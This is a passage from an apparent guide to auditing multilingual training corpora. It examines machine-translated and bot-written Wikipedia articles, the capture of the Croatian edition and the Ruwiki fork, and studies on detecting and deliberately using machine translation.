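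That result means very little, because the researchers had labelled the articles by their number of edits and the classifiers only had to rediscover that rule. The scores from the text alone, which ranged from 89% to 99%, are more informative because the wording played no part in the labels. Even these may overstate how well the classifiers detect template writing, since a classifier can do well by recognising astronomy if many of the template articles are about galaxies.

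A bigger problem is that 569,706 articles, or 77% of those available, fit neither description. These are the articles for which an auditor most needs a classifier, and the test didn't include any of them. An article that an Egyptian wrote last week might have one edit and one editor, like a template article, and a template article that several bots and casual editors had since edited might look human-written. The auditor could test the classifier on these articles by asking Egyptian readers to label a few hundred of them and comparing their labels with the classifier's.

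The table also shows a gap in Chen's rule. If an article has at most two editors, and one is the ordinary account that created it, bots can't make up more than half of its editors. If the two accounts published through their own programs instead of Content Translation, Chen's rule would have missed all 155,275 articles the researchers labelled as template translations.

### Asking people who read the language

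Someone has to read a translation to tell whether it is good or has been corrected, because records and word counts can't show either. Volunteers who work on Wikipedia in four African languages estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine-translated text.

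The African figures are informal estimates, and volunteers who fix bad translations may overestimate how common they are. The Inuktitut figure comes from an audit, but the audit counted any page that contained some machine translation, so the machine-translated share of the text could be well below two thirds. The audit also left out the shortest pages.

An auditor can estimate the share of bot-written or machine-translated articles more reliably by drawing articles at random and having two fluent readers judge each one separately. With 200 articles, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Including some articles whose authors are known, as in the test for Scots, would show how often the readers are wrong. Newer software makes fewer obvious mistakes in many languages, so judging the articles will probably become harder.

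### Whether such text harms models

Many researchers argue that automated articles make models worse as well as less representative. In a 2023 study, Alshahrani and colleagues trained separate models on each Arabic edition of Wikipedia.

Some of these models represent each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector. If the vectors capture meaning, subtracting Cairo's vector from Egypt's and adding Rabat's should give a vector close to Morocco's. The team wrote 1,520 such questions about the capitals, currencies, nationalities and continents of 20 Arab countries. They also trained small language models to fill in a missing word, and tested them on 160 sentences about the same facts. The first test in the table counts only a model's first answer, while the second counts a correct answer anywhere in its top ten.

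| Edition | Words, millions | Word analogies | Missing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 259 | 53.9% | 43.1% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 66 | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 0.7 | 1.9% | 0% |

The Egyptian models did far worse than the Standard Arabic ones despite having more articles, but they had only a quarter as many words. The Moroccan models, trained on the edition that the researchers consider small but representative, did worst of all. Size clearly matters a great deal, and this comparison can't separate its effect from that of template translation. The auditor could cut the Standard Arabic text to 66 million words and retrain the models. The questions are also about basic geography, so they wouldn't show whether a model had learned anything about life in Egypt.

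A cleaner test compared models trained on the same edition with and without its bot articles. Without the bot articles, four of the five word-analogy models trained on the Standard Arabic edition scored 0.2 to 1.7 points higher, and the fifth scored 0.7 lower. The score on missing words rose from 43.1% to 45.6%, a difference of four sentences out of 160. For the Moroccan edition, most analogy scores fell slightly.

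These changes are small, but removing 40% of the Standard Arabic articles removed only about 3% of the words, probably because the extraction software had already discarded the shortest stubs. The researchers conclude that adding automated text can be counterproductive, but a safer conclusion is that the bot articles contributed almost nothing to these scores. The test also doesn't measure the effect of template translation, because the team left out the Egyptian edition, which had only 15 listed bot articles to remove.

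Tatariya and colleagues tested many more languages. They cleaned each edition by removing duplicates, near-duplicates and characters from foreign scripts. For 50 languages, they then trained one small model on the raw text and another on the cleaned text, and compared how well the two sorted sentences by topic. Most scores changed by less than five points. Cebuano improved from 39% to 51%, but Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, fell from 27% to 15%. The cleaning had removed over half of Acehnese's 13,000 articles, and the small model had no other training data. When the team instead continued training a larger model already trained on other languages, cleaning the Acehnese text raised the score from 45% to 53%.

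As a control, the team trained models on random samples of each edition that matched the cleaned version in size. These models did much worse, which suggests that cleaning removed the least useful text. But the average score fell from 61% to 51% even in the group of editions that lost the least to cleaning. A random sample of matching size should have contained almost all the text in those editions, so something else about the training probably accounts for part of the difference.

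Results on other tests were mixed. On a four-choice reading test, models further trained on raw Wikipedia text averaged 25%, the same as guessing, and those further trained on cleaned text averaged 30%. But when the team trained a single model on 100 editions, cleaning lowered its average on a test of logical inference from 44% to 43%.

All these models are tiny and old by today's standards. The single-language ones had about 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and the largest one the team trained from scratch had about 100 million. The models also only classify text or fill gaps in it, and don't write text as a chatbot does. The team also tried newer generative models, but found signs that these had already learned from Wikipedia, which made a fair comparison impossible.

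The experiments show that a developer can usually remove repetitive articles without losing much, except where very little text would remain. They don't test the more serious worry that MIT Technology Review describes. Translation software learns a small language partly from Wikipedia, editors use the software to add more articles, and the next version learns from the last one's mistakes. This could matter most for languages with little other text. In 2020, Wikipedia reportedly made up more than half of the training data for models that translated some African languages, including Yoruba and Shona. A model could sort sentences by topic well and still write Yoruba that no Yoruba speaker would, so testing for this harm would require native speakers to judge what models write.

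### The case for translation tools

Translation software can also help speakers of a language write the articles they want. A few dozen volunteers will never produce a large encyclopedia if they have to write every sentence from scratch. A Yoruba-speaking nurse could use the software to translate an article on malaria, then correct the wording, cut what doesn't apply in Nigeria and add what does. In a 2022 paper on research with Wikipedia's language editions, Isaac Johnson and Emily Lescak urged researchers to give editors translation models for more languages.

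Template translation leaves out most of this human involvement. As Alshahrani and colleagues argue, the choice of topic and facts reflects an author's values even when every sentence is true. In the Egyptian edition, a database query determined most of the topics and facts, and better translation software wouldn't have changed that. The nurse chooses the subject herself, though much of the content still comes from whoever wrote the original.

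This works only if the people using the tool know the language, and most of those who used it for Greenlandic didn't. Speakers can also be careless, and the volunteers' estimates for the four African languages suggest that a great many translations go uncorrected.

An auditor therefore shouldn't treat the Content Translation tag as grounds for deletion. Swahili had usable articles on 106 of Chen's 150 concepts, and removing the 44 that Chen flagged would leave 62. Deleting every tagged article would also penalise editors who used Wikipedia's tool openly, while missing translations pasted in from elsewhere. It would be better to have Swahili speakers read a sample of the tagged articles, and to record separately whether a speaker chose the subject and whether anyone corrected the text. Uncorrected articles are bad material for teaching a model Swahili. Corrected ones can teach it good Swahili,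 but they are weaker evidence of what Swahili speakers would have written without an English article to start from.

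## Checking who controls a language edition of Wikipedia

An auditor who has identified the bots and translations knows who contributed to an edition, but not who decided which contributions stayed. Administrators have the most say, since they can delete articles, lock pages and block editors. According to *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026), candidates for administrator usually face a public discussion or vote and typically need about two-thirds support. Some administrators are also bureaucrats, who can appoint or remove other administrators, or checkusers, who can see the IP addresses behind accounts to help detect when one person uses several.

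A few people with these powers can control an edition without writing much of it. They can undo edits they dislike, lock an article in the form they prefer and block anyone who objects. Authorship statistics may still show many active editors, because an editor counts as active even if their work is removed within an hour. When administrators delete an article, the public can no longer see its edit history either.

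Project capture occurs when a small group holds lasting control of an edition and uses administrators' powers in ways that break Wikipedia's rules. The best-documented case is the Croatian edition.

### The Croatian case

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, and linguists often treat the three as varieties of one language, Serbo-Croatian. Each has its own Wikipedia, alongside an older Serbo-Croatian edition. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) compares the editions' sizes using monthly averages since 2016.

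| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Readers' devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

Croatian has about 4.9 million native speakers and Serbian 7.3 million, so the Croatian edition had 37 active editors per million speakers and the Serbian one 44. A small group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian edition from at least 2011 until 2020, which covers most of the period, but an auditor would have found nothing alarming in these figures.

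The group distorted the edition's coverage of history. Between 2017 and 2020, the edition described Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime during the Second World War, as a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* lists other examples, including the claim that Hitler attacked Poland because Poles had committed genocide against Germans.

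Administrators blocked editors who disagreed with them and reverted their edits. They also used false accounts, known as sockpuppets, to sway discussions and elections. One of the most active administrators had about 80 sockpuppets. Such accounts can inflate a captured edition's count of active editors, because each one that edits often enough is counted as a separate person.

Editors had complained since about 2007 and newspapers since 2010, but several attempts to remove the group failed. In November 2020, the group's leader, who edited as Kubura, was permanently banned from every edition after a discussion among volunteers from across Wikipedia. In *Croatian Wikipedia*, Smallbones quotes a participant who said Kubura had an "army of socks" (extra accounts secretly run by one person).

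In June 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation published an outside expert's assessment of Croatian Wikipedia. The expert, who remained anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment, concluded that ideologically driven users had dominated the edition. They partly blamed splitting Serbo-Croatian into national editions, which had sorted editors by political viewpoint. They recommended choosing administrators jointly with the sister editions and considering a merger, and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risks of separate editions.

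### Why the Serbian edition escaped

The division into national editions can't be the whole explanation, because nobody captured the Serbian or Bosnian edition. To find out why, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022. Five worked mainly on the Croatian edition, four on the Serbian, and one on the English. The other five, including a Foundation employee, worked across many editions. The researchers drew three explanations from the interviews.

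The Croatian and Serbian editions were valuable targets for nationalists because they had large audiences and readers who cared about national history. The Serbo-Croatian edition had neither. One interviewee called it a place for "outcasts", and another said it was invisible to most Croatian internet users. This could explain why nobody captured the two smaller editions, but not why the Croatian and Serbian ones fared so differently.

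**Openness of local offices.** A founder of the Serbian edition recalled offering administrator powers to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat powers after two. Another editor described the resulting leadership as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. In the Croatian edition, the founders became less involved between 2005 and 2007. Their successors promoted people they knew and coordinated decisions in private chats on Discord and Telegram. According to one interviewee, a leading administrator installed two friendly checkusers, which removed the main defence against false accounts. The interviewee said one of the two later fabricated data to try to prove his own innocence.

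The Serbian edition had rules for removing administrators and for using blocks. The Croatian edition's page about administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021. Voters in the Serbian edition's administrator elections needed an account at least three months old and a certain number of recent edits, which made it harder to use sockpuppets (extra accounts run by the same person). Serbia also had an organised local association, Wikimedia Serbia, whose public work made a takeover harder to hide.

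These explanations are plausible, but two editions aren't enough to test them separately. The Serbian edition's offices were more open and it had more rules, so either difference might have been enough to protect it. Having few rules could also be a result of one group's control rather than a cause of it, since a group that already controls an edition has little reason to write rules for its own removal. The interviewees were describing events from up to 18 years earlier, and the account of the Serbian edition's early openness comes from one of its founders.

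The Serbian edition wasn't captured, but it wasn't neutral either. An early version of its article on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre played down the killings, and the Foundation's assessment pointed to possibly similar far-right editing there.

### Ruwiki, a copy edited to fit Russian law

The Croatian administrators were nationalists, not government agents. According to the assessment, they were apparently a mix of friends, ideological sympathisers and political allies, and the Croatian government was among the edition's critics. Ruwiki, a Russian case, is much closer to the state. It went online in June 2023 as a fork of Russian Wikipedia, meaning a copy that its new owners edit separately. Ruwiki's founder, Vladimir Medeyko, had directed Wikimedia RU, the association of Russian Wikipedia volunteers. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reports that Anton Gorelkin, a ruling-party member of parliament,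 supported the project.

Ruwiki's funding is disputed. Two sources told the news site The Bell (*Russia invests in a homemade Wikipedia*) that the money came from VTB, a leading state bank. Ruwiki denied that its investors had links to the state. Medeyko told Belsat (2024), a broadcaster based in Poland, that "this is not state money" and denied working to a state order, but he wouldn't name the investors.

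The changes to the text are much easier to establish. Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared 1,925,452 articles between May and September 2023. Each version of a Wikipedia article has an identification number, so the team looked up the number of Ruwiki's latest version of each article in Russian Wikipedia's history. A match meant that Ruwiki had an exact copy. Otherwise, the team found the last version the two sites shared and listed every sentence, source and category that Ruwiki's editors had added, deleted or altered.

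Ruwiki had changed only 33,664 articles, or 1.75%. Another 0.92% were missing or inaccessible, and the rest were identical. In nearly half of the changed articles, the wording was the same and only elements such as sources, labels or images differed. But the changed articles received about 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views.

To sort the changes by subject, the team had a language model summarise each one, grouped similar summaries, and used the same model to name the groups and check the results. The shares below are therefore approximate. They cover the 30,599 articles with the most common types of change.

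| Type of change | Share |
|---|---|
| Moving occupied Ukrainian territory to Russia | 24.2% |
| Updating page labels and geographical classifications | 18.2% |
| Labelling cultural and sexual topics, for example as "18+" | 11.8% |
| Replacing terms such as "invasion" and "war" | 11.2% |
| Removing notices that asked editors to take care | 10.4% |
| Altering or removing information on sanctions | 8.2% |
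| Adding legal labels to articles on medicines | 5.3% |
| Changing articles on LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

Territory, war terms and sanctions account for 44% of these changes, or roughly 13,400 articles. Those articles make up only 0.7% of the encyclopedia, but Ruwiki had changed 77.5% of the articles linked to both Russia and Ukraine. An auditor who read 200 articles chosen at random would expect to find about two with altered wording, and could easily conclude that the copy was faithful. If the auditor chose articles in proportion to their page views, the expected number would rise to about 19.

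Ruwiki's editors also made more of their edits on weekdays between 11 a.m. and 8 p.m. Moscow time (53%, compared with 40% on Russian Wikipedia). This could mean that many were paid, as the researchers suggest, or that Russian Wikipedia's editors live in more time zones. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) attributed much of the censorship to one account, Beginner6767, which removed links to independent media and altered several articles a day.

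The comparison is three years old and leaves out articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch. The site has also grown since. The Signpost wrote in June 2025 that Ruwiki had failed to attract readers, but Коммерсантъ's August 2026 interview with Medeyko, *«Вопрос достоверности данных становится критическим»*, puts its audience at 13 million users. Medeyko announced early on that Ruwiki's text would be used to train language models.

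### Pressure on existing editions

A government can also pressure the people who write an existing edition. Russia's internet regulator has demanded that the Wikimedia Foundation remove articles about the war in Ukraine, and courts have fined it for refusing. The Foundation appears to have ignored the demands and has not paid the fines, according to Kolomychenko's *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as “Undesirable?”* (2026). Kolomychenko also reports that, early in the war, users noticed many edits from IP addresses belonging to Russian state agencies. The addresses are good evidence of where the edits came from, but not that anyone ordered them.

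On 19 November 2026, Russia's Prosecutor General accused the Foundation of a "targeted information campaign" to destabilise the country and warned that it could become an "undesirable" organisation. Meduza's *Wikipedia editors in Russia could face prosecution* (2026) notes that prosecutors didn't say what they considered destabilising. Mediazona's *Citation incoming* (2026) explains that cooperating with an "undesirable" organisation, donating to it or sharing its links can lead to fines and long prison sentences.

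Kolomychenko argues that Russia has held off blocking Wikipedia because people could still read it through a VPN but could no longer edit it. A block or a wave of prosecutions could therefore shift control of Russian Wikipedia toward people abroad, even if no administrator did anything wrong.

The evidence on other editions is thinner:

- **Azerbaijani.** In a public complaint that closed in July 2019, editors alleged that a few people abused blocks, ran false accounts and made decisions in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups. They linked this to distorted history, especially about the Armenian genocide. One administrator lost their powers, and a steward, a volunteer with authority across all editions, acknowledged that the problems went deeper. As Kharazian and colleagues describe it, the case closely resembles the Croatian one, but it doesn't establish that the government was involved.
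- **Kazakh and Uzbek.** The Signpost (2025) summarises a German newspaper's report that the Kazakh edition covers human rights violations under the current president and his family's offshore assets. That counts against complete government control, though not against pressure on other subjects. An Uzbek editor, Nataev, reported no conflict with the government since 2016 but believed that editors censored themselves. Articles on child labour and the 2005 Andijan massacre, for example, didn't go into much depth.
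- **Chinese.** Asikin-Garmager and colleagues list editing by the state and prosecutions of editors among the pressures on this edition. Mainland editors also discussed reporting Hong Kong colleagues to the police, as described earlier, but private citizens can make such threats without instructions from Beijing.
- **Arabic.** The imprisonment of editors in Saudi Arabia and Syria, mentioned earlier, doesn't show that either government controls the Arabic edition.

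Self-censorship is particularly hard to detect because it leaves no deletion, block or revert in the records. The Foundation also withholds editor counts for countries where editors are at risk, which makes detection even harder.

### Checks an auditor can run

*A preliminary approach to knowledge integrity risk assessment in Wikipedia projects* (Aragón and Sáez-Trumper, 2021) proposes simple measures for comparing editions, such as the shares of blocked accounts and locked articles. An auditor can use these measures to decide where to look, but almost any result could also come from an honestly run edition.

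To measure turnover among administrators, the auditor should use the public logs to list everyone who blocked users or deleted or protected pages each year. The official list of administrators leaves out about a third of the people who take these actions on the Russian, Japanese and Persian editions, because they belong to other user groups.

Low turnover among administrators is common, so it is weak evidence that one group controls an edition. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues found no net change in the number of active administrators in a third of 284 editions between 2018 and 2025. In the six editions they surveyed, 76% of administrators expected to be in the role two years later. High turnover doesn't prove that an edition is open either, since a ruling group can keep appointing its friends. The auditor should therefore check whether many voters in administrator elections had new accounts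 or did little except vote, and whether any critic of the current administrators has ever won.

**Blocks of established editors.** Most editions block many vandals and spammers, so the overall block rate is a poor guide. Suppose one edition has blocked 2,000 accounts, ten of which had made more than 100 useful edits, and another has blocked 300, including 30 such accounts. The second is more worrying despite its lower total. The auditor should read the reasons given for those 30 blocks. One interviewee recalled that an administrator on the Croatian edition blocked someone for pointing out its far-right bias and cited a rule against hate speech. A low rate can also mislead if the critics have already left.

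**Reverts by a few accounts.** The auditor can calculate what share of all reverts the five busiest accounts made. In a small edition, one or two conscientious volunteers may make nearly all of them because nobody else is checking for vandalism, so the auditor also has to look at what the accounts remove. If they mostly remove spam, the edition probably just has too few editors. If they repeatedly remove well-sourced text by experienced editors, always on the same side of a dispute, capture is more likely.

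The auditor should choose contentious subjects before reading the articles, then compare the basic facts and sources across language editions. Comparing articles on the Jasenovac concentration camp would have quickly exposed the problem in the Croatian edition. But honestly edited editions also differ. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) found that the English, Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions tended to portray their own side in wars as more powerful or more in control of events, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions did the opposite. Where fewer people did most of the editing, articles also tended to portray opponents as less in control. This correlation doesn't show that the dominant editors caused the difference or broke any rules.

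The auditor can check whether an edition has a written procedure for removing administrators, though small, honest communities often lack one. A steward told Kharazian and colleagues that when a project has only two or three people who know each other well, they may not feel they need one. When an edition has fewer than three active administrators, volunteers with powers across all of Wikipedia also oversee it, so its local officials have less control than they may seem to.

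**Geographic diversity.** Aragón and Sáez-Trumper also measured how widely each edition's edits are spread across countries, using entropy,

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is country i's share of the edits. If all edits come from one country, S is 0, and if four countries contribute equally, it is 1.39. The Arabic, English and Spanish editions scored high, and the Italian, Polish and Korean ones low. Low diversity may make it easier for one national viewpoint to dominate, but any language spoken mainly in one country will score low, however well its edition works.

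The only active administrator of the Greenlandic edition kept deleting articles and faced no local opposition. The deletions were an honest attempt to clean it up, but the edition would have looked suspicious on several of these measures. An auditor needs several signs that point the same way, and then needs to read the disputes behind them, ideally with speakers of the language who have no stake in the edition.

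### Why the date of the copy matters

As with Scots, an old copy keeps text that editors have since replaced. A model trained on a 2019 copy of the Croatian edition would learn that Jasenovac was a labour camp, but a reader who checked Wikipedia today would find a different description. A somewhat newer copy may have similar problems, because the Foundation's assessment warned in 2021 that the recovery was incomplete, and the edition's blocking policy was still a draft in October 2022.

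A corpus made from web crawls may have no single date. FineWeb2, for example, combines crawls from different years, and other websites often republish Wikipedia articles and leave them unchanged for years. Removing duplicates doesn't reliably solve this, because the software could keep the captured version and discard the repaired one, or keep Ruwiki's version of an article instead of the original.

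An auditor with access to the corpus can test for this directly. Using Wikipedia's page histories, the auditor can collect sentences that were in the Croatian edition in 2019 but gone a few years later. Any that appear in the corpus probably come from the captured edition or a copy of it. For Ruwiki, Trokhymovych and colleagues have published their dataset of changes, so the auditor can search for sentences that Ruwiki's editors added. If the corpus has an article in Ruwiki's wording without the passages those editors deleted, the developers probably collected it from Ruwiki, even if its label lists a different source.

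## Detecting machine translation on the wider web

Outside Wikipedia, most web pages have no public edit history, so an auditor can't look up who created a text or whether they used a translation tool. The auditor has to find machine translation by comparing pages with one another, looking for traces in their code, or examining their wording.

### Counting the languages a sentence appears in

The best-known estimate comes from Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. Their method had five steps:

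1. They started with ccMatrix, a public collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl archives, dated December 2017 to February 2020. Its creators had used a program called LASER to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with the same meaning get similar numbers whatever their language, so close matches are probably translations.
2. They joined pairs that shared a sentence. If English "hello" is paired with Spanish "hola" and also with Portuguese "olá", all three go into one group.
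3. They removed duplicates, including sentences that differed only in details such as punctuation. This left 6.38 billion sentences in 2.19 billion groups, covering 90 languages.
4. They counted the languages in each group. Groups with three or more languages are called multi-way parallel text.
5. They scored a million translations in each of eight language directions, such as English to German, with a program that predicts how human judges would rate a translation.

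| Languages in the group | Groups, millions | Sentences, millions | Share of sentences | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,368 | 2,736 | 42.9% | 74.5 |
| 3–4 | 573 | 1,895 | 29.7% | 72.7 |
| 5–7 | 177 | 1,004 | 15.7% | 70.4 |
| 8 or more | 70 | 745 | 11.7% | 68.3 |

Paying people to translate a page into eight languages is expensive, and organisations that do it, such as the European Union, usually care about the result. With software, each extra language costs almost nothing, but the translations contain more mistakes. Text that exists in many languages scores an average of 6.2 points lower for quality than other translations, and the score is lower in all eight translation directions. If people had produced most of this text, it should score at least as well as other translations. A check on French and German found the same pattern among sentences of similar length.

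These averages don't identify individual sentences as machine-made, since a sentence that appears in ten languages could also be a Bible verse. The scores cover only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, so the evidence for smaller languages is mainly the number of languages in each group. LASER also scored machine translations as closer to the original than human ones in every translation direction the team tested, so the collection probably contains a larger share of machine translation than translated text on the web does.

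### Small languages and low-value pages

Sentences in the ten languages with the most text belonged to groups of translations spanning 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least text. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation produced most of the translated text in smaller languages and a large part of all web text in those languages.

The second conclusion is less certain. The team needed the total number of sentences in a language to calculate what share was translated, and it had that total for only the 54 largest of the 90 languages. Bible translations also make up much of the text in many small languages, and they would naturally appear in large groups. An auditor who repeats this test should first remove known religious sites and see how far the average falls.

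English sentences that exist in eight or more languages average 60 characters, compared with 104 for those that exist in only two, and are easier for a language model to predict. When professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, conversation and opinion accounted for 40.1% of the sentences that exist in eight or more languages and 22.5% of those that exist in two.

The team then searched the web for 100 of these conversation and opinion sentences. Most came from articles that needed little expertise to write, such as advice on being taken more seriously at work or tips for new boat owners. The English showed no signs of being a translation, so the articles were probably written in English and then translated by software. Thompson and colleagues suspect that site owners did this to earn advertising money, but didn't trace the owners.

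### What the 57% figure means

The study is often quoted as showing that 57% of the web is machine-translated. The actual figure is

3.64 billion sentences in groups of three or more languages / 6.38 billion sentences in all groups = 57.1%.

The denominator includes only sentences for which ccMatrix had found a translation, which leaves out most sentences on the web. Only 9.4% of the distinct English sentences in the crawls had at least one translation, and 17.5% of the French ones. VICE's *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web Is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine* used the wrong denominator when it reported that "over half of the sentences on the web" had been translated into two or more languages.

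The 57% is the share of the 6.38 billion sentences that are in groups of three or more languages, not the share that are machine-translated. A group usually includes the original sentence, which a person may have written. If each of the 820 million groups of this size contains one original, the other 2.82 billion sentences are translations, or 44% of the total, and people translated some of those. But some of the sentences in groups of two are also machine translations. The study therefore doesn't give a machine-translated share for the web, or even for the translated part of it.

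### What the method misses

If a Hausa news site runs American articles through translation software, its sentences may exist only in English and Hausa, which puts them in groups of two alongside the work of professional translators. If the crawler never collected the American articles, the Hausa sentences may belong to no group at all. LASER also finds fewer of the existing translations in small languages, which lowers the count further.

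Quality scores become less useful as translation software improves, because fluent machine translations into ten languages may score as well as human ones. And if someone asks a language model to write an article in Hausa from scratch, there is no original to match it with. The archives in the study end in February 2020, before chatbots were in common use, so its figures don't show how much such text is online today.

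### Traces in the code and human readers

Many sites use a plug-in that translates their pages automatically and leaves recognisable tags in the code. The developers of ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web text, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules based on such plug-ins removed most of the sentence pairs they had collected in small languages that popular translation systems support. Converting pages to plain text removes the tags, so an auditor has to look for them in the original crawl.

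*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a large corpus from which the developers had removed pages with such tags. A classifier still labelled 3.3% of the remaining English documents as machine-translated. The classifier sorts text into 25 genres, including machine translation, and its overall score was 77 out of 100 on the five languages it was trained on and 66 on 11 others. Its accuracy on machine translation alone could be higher or lower. The developers acknowledge that they removed only a limited amount of machine-generated text, because it remains difficult to detect.

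Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) describe the next version of the corpus in *HPLT 3.0*. They had speakers of 23 languages check samples for "unnatural" text. The estimated share was 0% to 5% for Yoruba and 24% to 30% for Czech. But the label covered spam and repeated website text as well as very obvious machine translation, and one Czech reader marked 34% of the texts as unnatural while another marked only 1%. To estimate how much text is machine-translated, an auditor should give machine translation a separate label and use two readers, as with Wikipedia articles.

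### Detectors that examine the wording

In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) report the most detailed recent test of automatic detectors. They collected human translations in English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans, then had several systems translate the same source sentences. The detectors had to tell the human and machine versions apart without seeing the source.

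General-purpose models did badly when asked directly to identify machine translations. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 recognised 37% to 46% of the machine translations in a set of conversational Swahili sentences, and mistook 17% to 23% of the human translations for machine output. On a second Swahili set, they recognised only 14% to 27% of the machine translations. Showing them six labelled examples made little consistent difference. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better.

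Errors this large make a corpus estimate very unstable. Suppose Claude Opus 4 flags 25% of a Swahili corpus. In the conversational test, it caught 37% of machine translations and wrongly flagged 17% of human ones. With the correction used earlier for non-native writing, the machine-translated share is

(0.25 − 0.17) / (0.37 − 0.17) = 40%.

If the model wrongly flags 20% of the human text in this corpus instead of 17%, the estimate drops to 29%.

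Smaller models trained for the task did better, especially when given passages of up to 300 tokens instead of single sentences. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on human and machine text, so guessing would give 50%. Each range covers two models.

| Language and type of text | Single sentences | Longer passages |
|---|---|---|
| English, EU legislation | 66–71% | 66–80% |
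| Spanish, EU legislation | 64–65% | 69–77% |
| Afrikaans, conversational | 67–75% | 80–94% |
| Swahili, conversational | 55–59% | 62–84% |

The results for Afrikaans and Swahili are probably too optimistic, because the test used only translation systems that the detectors had been trained on. The English and Spanish tests also included unfamiliar systems. On Spanish medical text, one detector caught 94% of passages translated by familiar systems and 82% of those translated by unfamiliar ones. A web corpus contains the output of dozens of systems from the past 20 years.

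All the human examples were translations too, so this test doesn't show how often the detectors would mistake a Swahili blog for machine output. An auditor mostly needs to distinguish machine translation from text that someone originally wrote in Swahili, and would have to measure that error rate on local text whose authors are known.

### What a perfect translation still carries over

Translation errors may become rarer, but a translation also keeps the subject and assumptions of the original. Take an English sentence from an imaginary health website:

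*Before school starts this fall, ask your pediatrician about a flu shot.*

A reasonable Swahili translation is *Kabla ya shule kufunguliwa vuli hii, muulize daktari wako wa watoto kuhusu chanjo ya mafua.* The grammar is fine, but the advice makes little sense in Tanzania, where the school year starts in January. *Vuli*, the usual word for autumn in translations, is also the East African name for the short rains, which fall from about October to December. The advice is also meant for families who have their own children's doctor and routinely get flu vaccines every year, and few Tanzanian families do.

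A model would learn almost nothing from one such sentence. But if it trained on thousands of similar ones and few by Tanzanians, it could learn to write about *vuli* as the time when leaves fall and children go back to school. Such text covers the United States, even though it is in Swahili. Translation also carries over American names, prices, laws and holidays.

A detector that looks for clumsy wording would miss this problem. The auditor could list the places, institutions and public figures in a sample of documents and calculate what share belong to countries where people speak the language. A low share shows that a model could learn little about Tanzania from the text, but it doesn't prove that the text was translated, because Tanzanians also write about English football.

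### Translating English on purpose

Some developers deliberately create machine-translated text because their language has too little original text. *MultiSynt/MT*, described at the start, is the largest open example. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes translating 100 billion tokens of educational English web pages into languages including Indonesian, Swahili and Welsh. The software split each page into sentences, translated them one at a time and put the page back together.

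Translated text can easily outweigh the rest of a language's training data. Oepen and colleagues also translated English pages into 36 languages and language variants, which produced about 3.3 trillion tokens. If these were spread evenly, Basque, one of the 36, would have about 92 billion. Their web crawl has only 3.2 billion tokens of Basque, so a developer who used everything would have about 29 translated tokens for every crawled one. Oepen and colleagues say early experiments were encouraging, but call for deeper study of the risks before others rely on such data.

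Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, measured what models gain from translated text. They trained small Indonesian and Tamil models on ordinary text in each language, on text translated from English, or on translated text followed by some ordinary text. The table shows accuracy for the largest Indonesian models, which have 774 million parameters.

| Test | Indonesian only (4.3 billion tokens) | Translated only (2.9 billion) | Translated (2.9 billion), then Indonesian (1 billion) |
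|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative opinion | 63.7% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| Logical inference | 56.6% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Grammar | 57.4% | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Toxic language | 54.7% | 45.2% | 48.3% |

The combination matched or beat ordinary Indonesian on the first two tests with less than a quarter as much Indonesian text. Translated text alone did not help with grammar, where guessing would score 50%. It helped only a little with recognizing toxic language, which depends on knowing what people in a society find insulting. A model with no language training scored 41.0% on that test. Translated text added about 4 points, and ordinary Indonesian added about 14.

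In Tamil, models trained on the combination scored higher than models trained on ordinary Tamil on every test where the models did better than chance, even though the translations were poor. The translation software scored 4.6 for Tamil and 38.7 for Indonesian on a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. Some of the gains may come from the design of the tests. For every test except the grammar test, each model was first trained on English examples translated into its language, which may have favoured models already trained on translated text.

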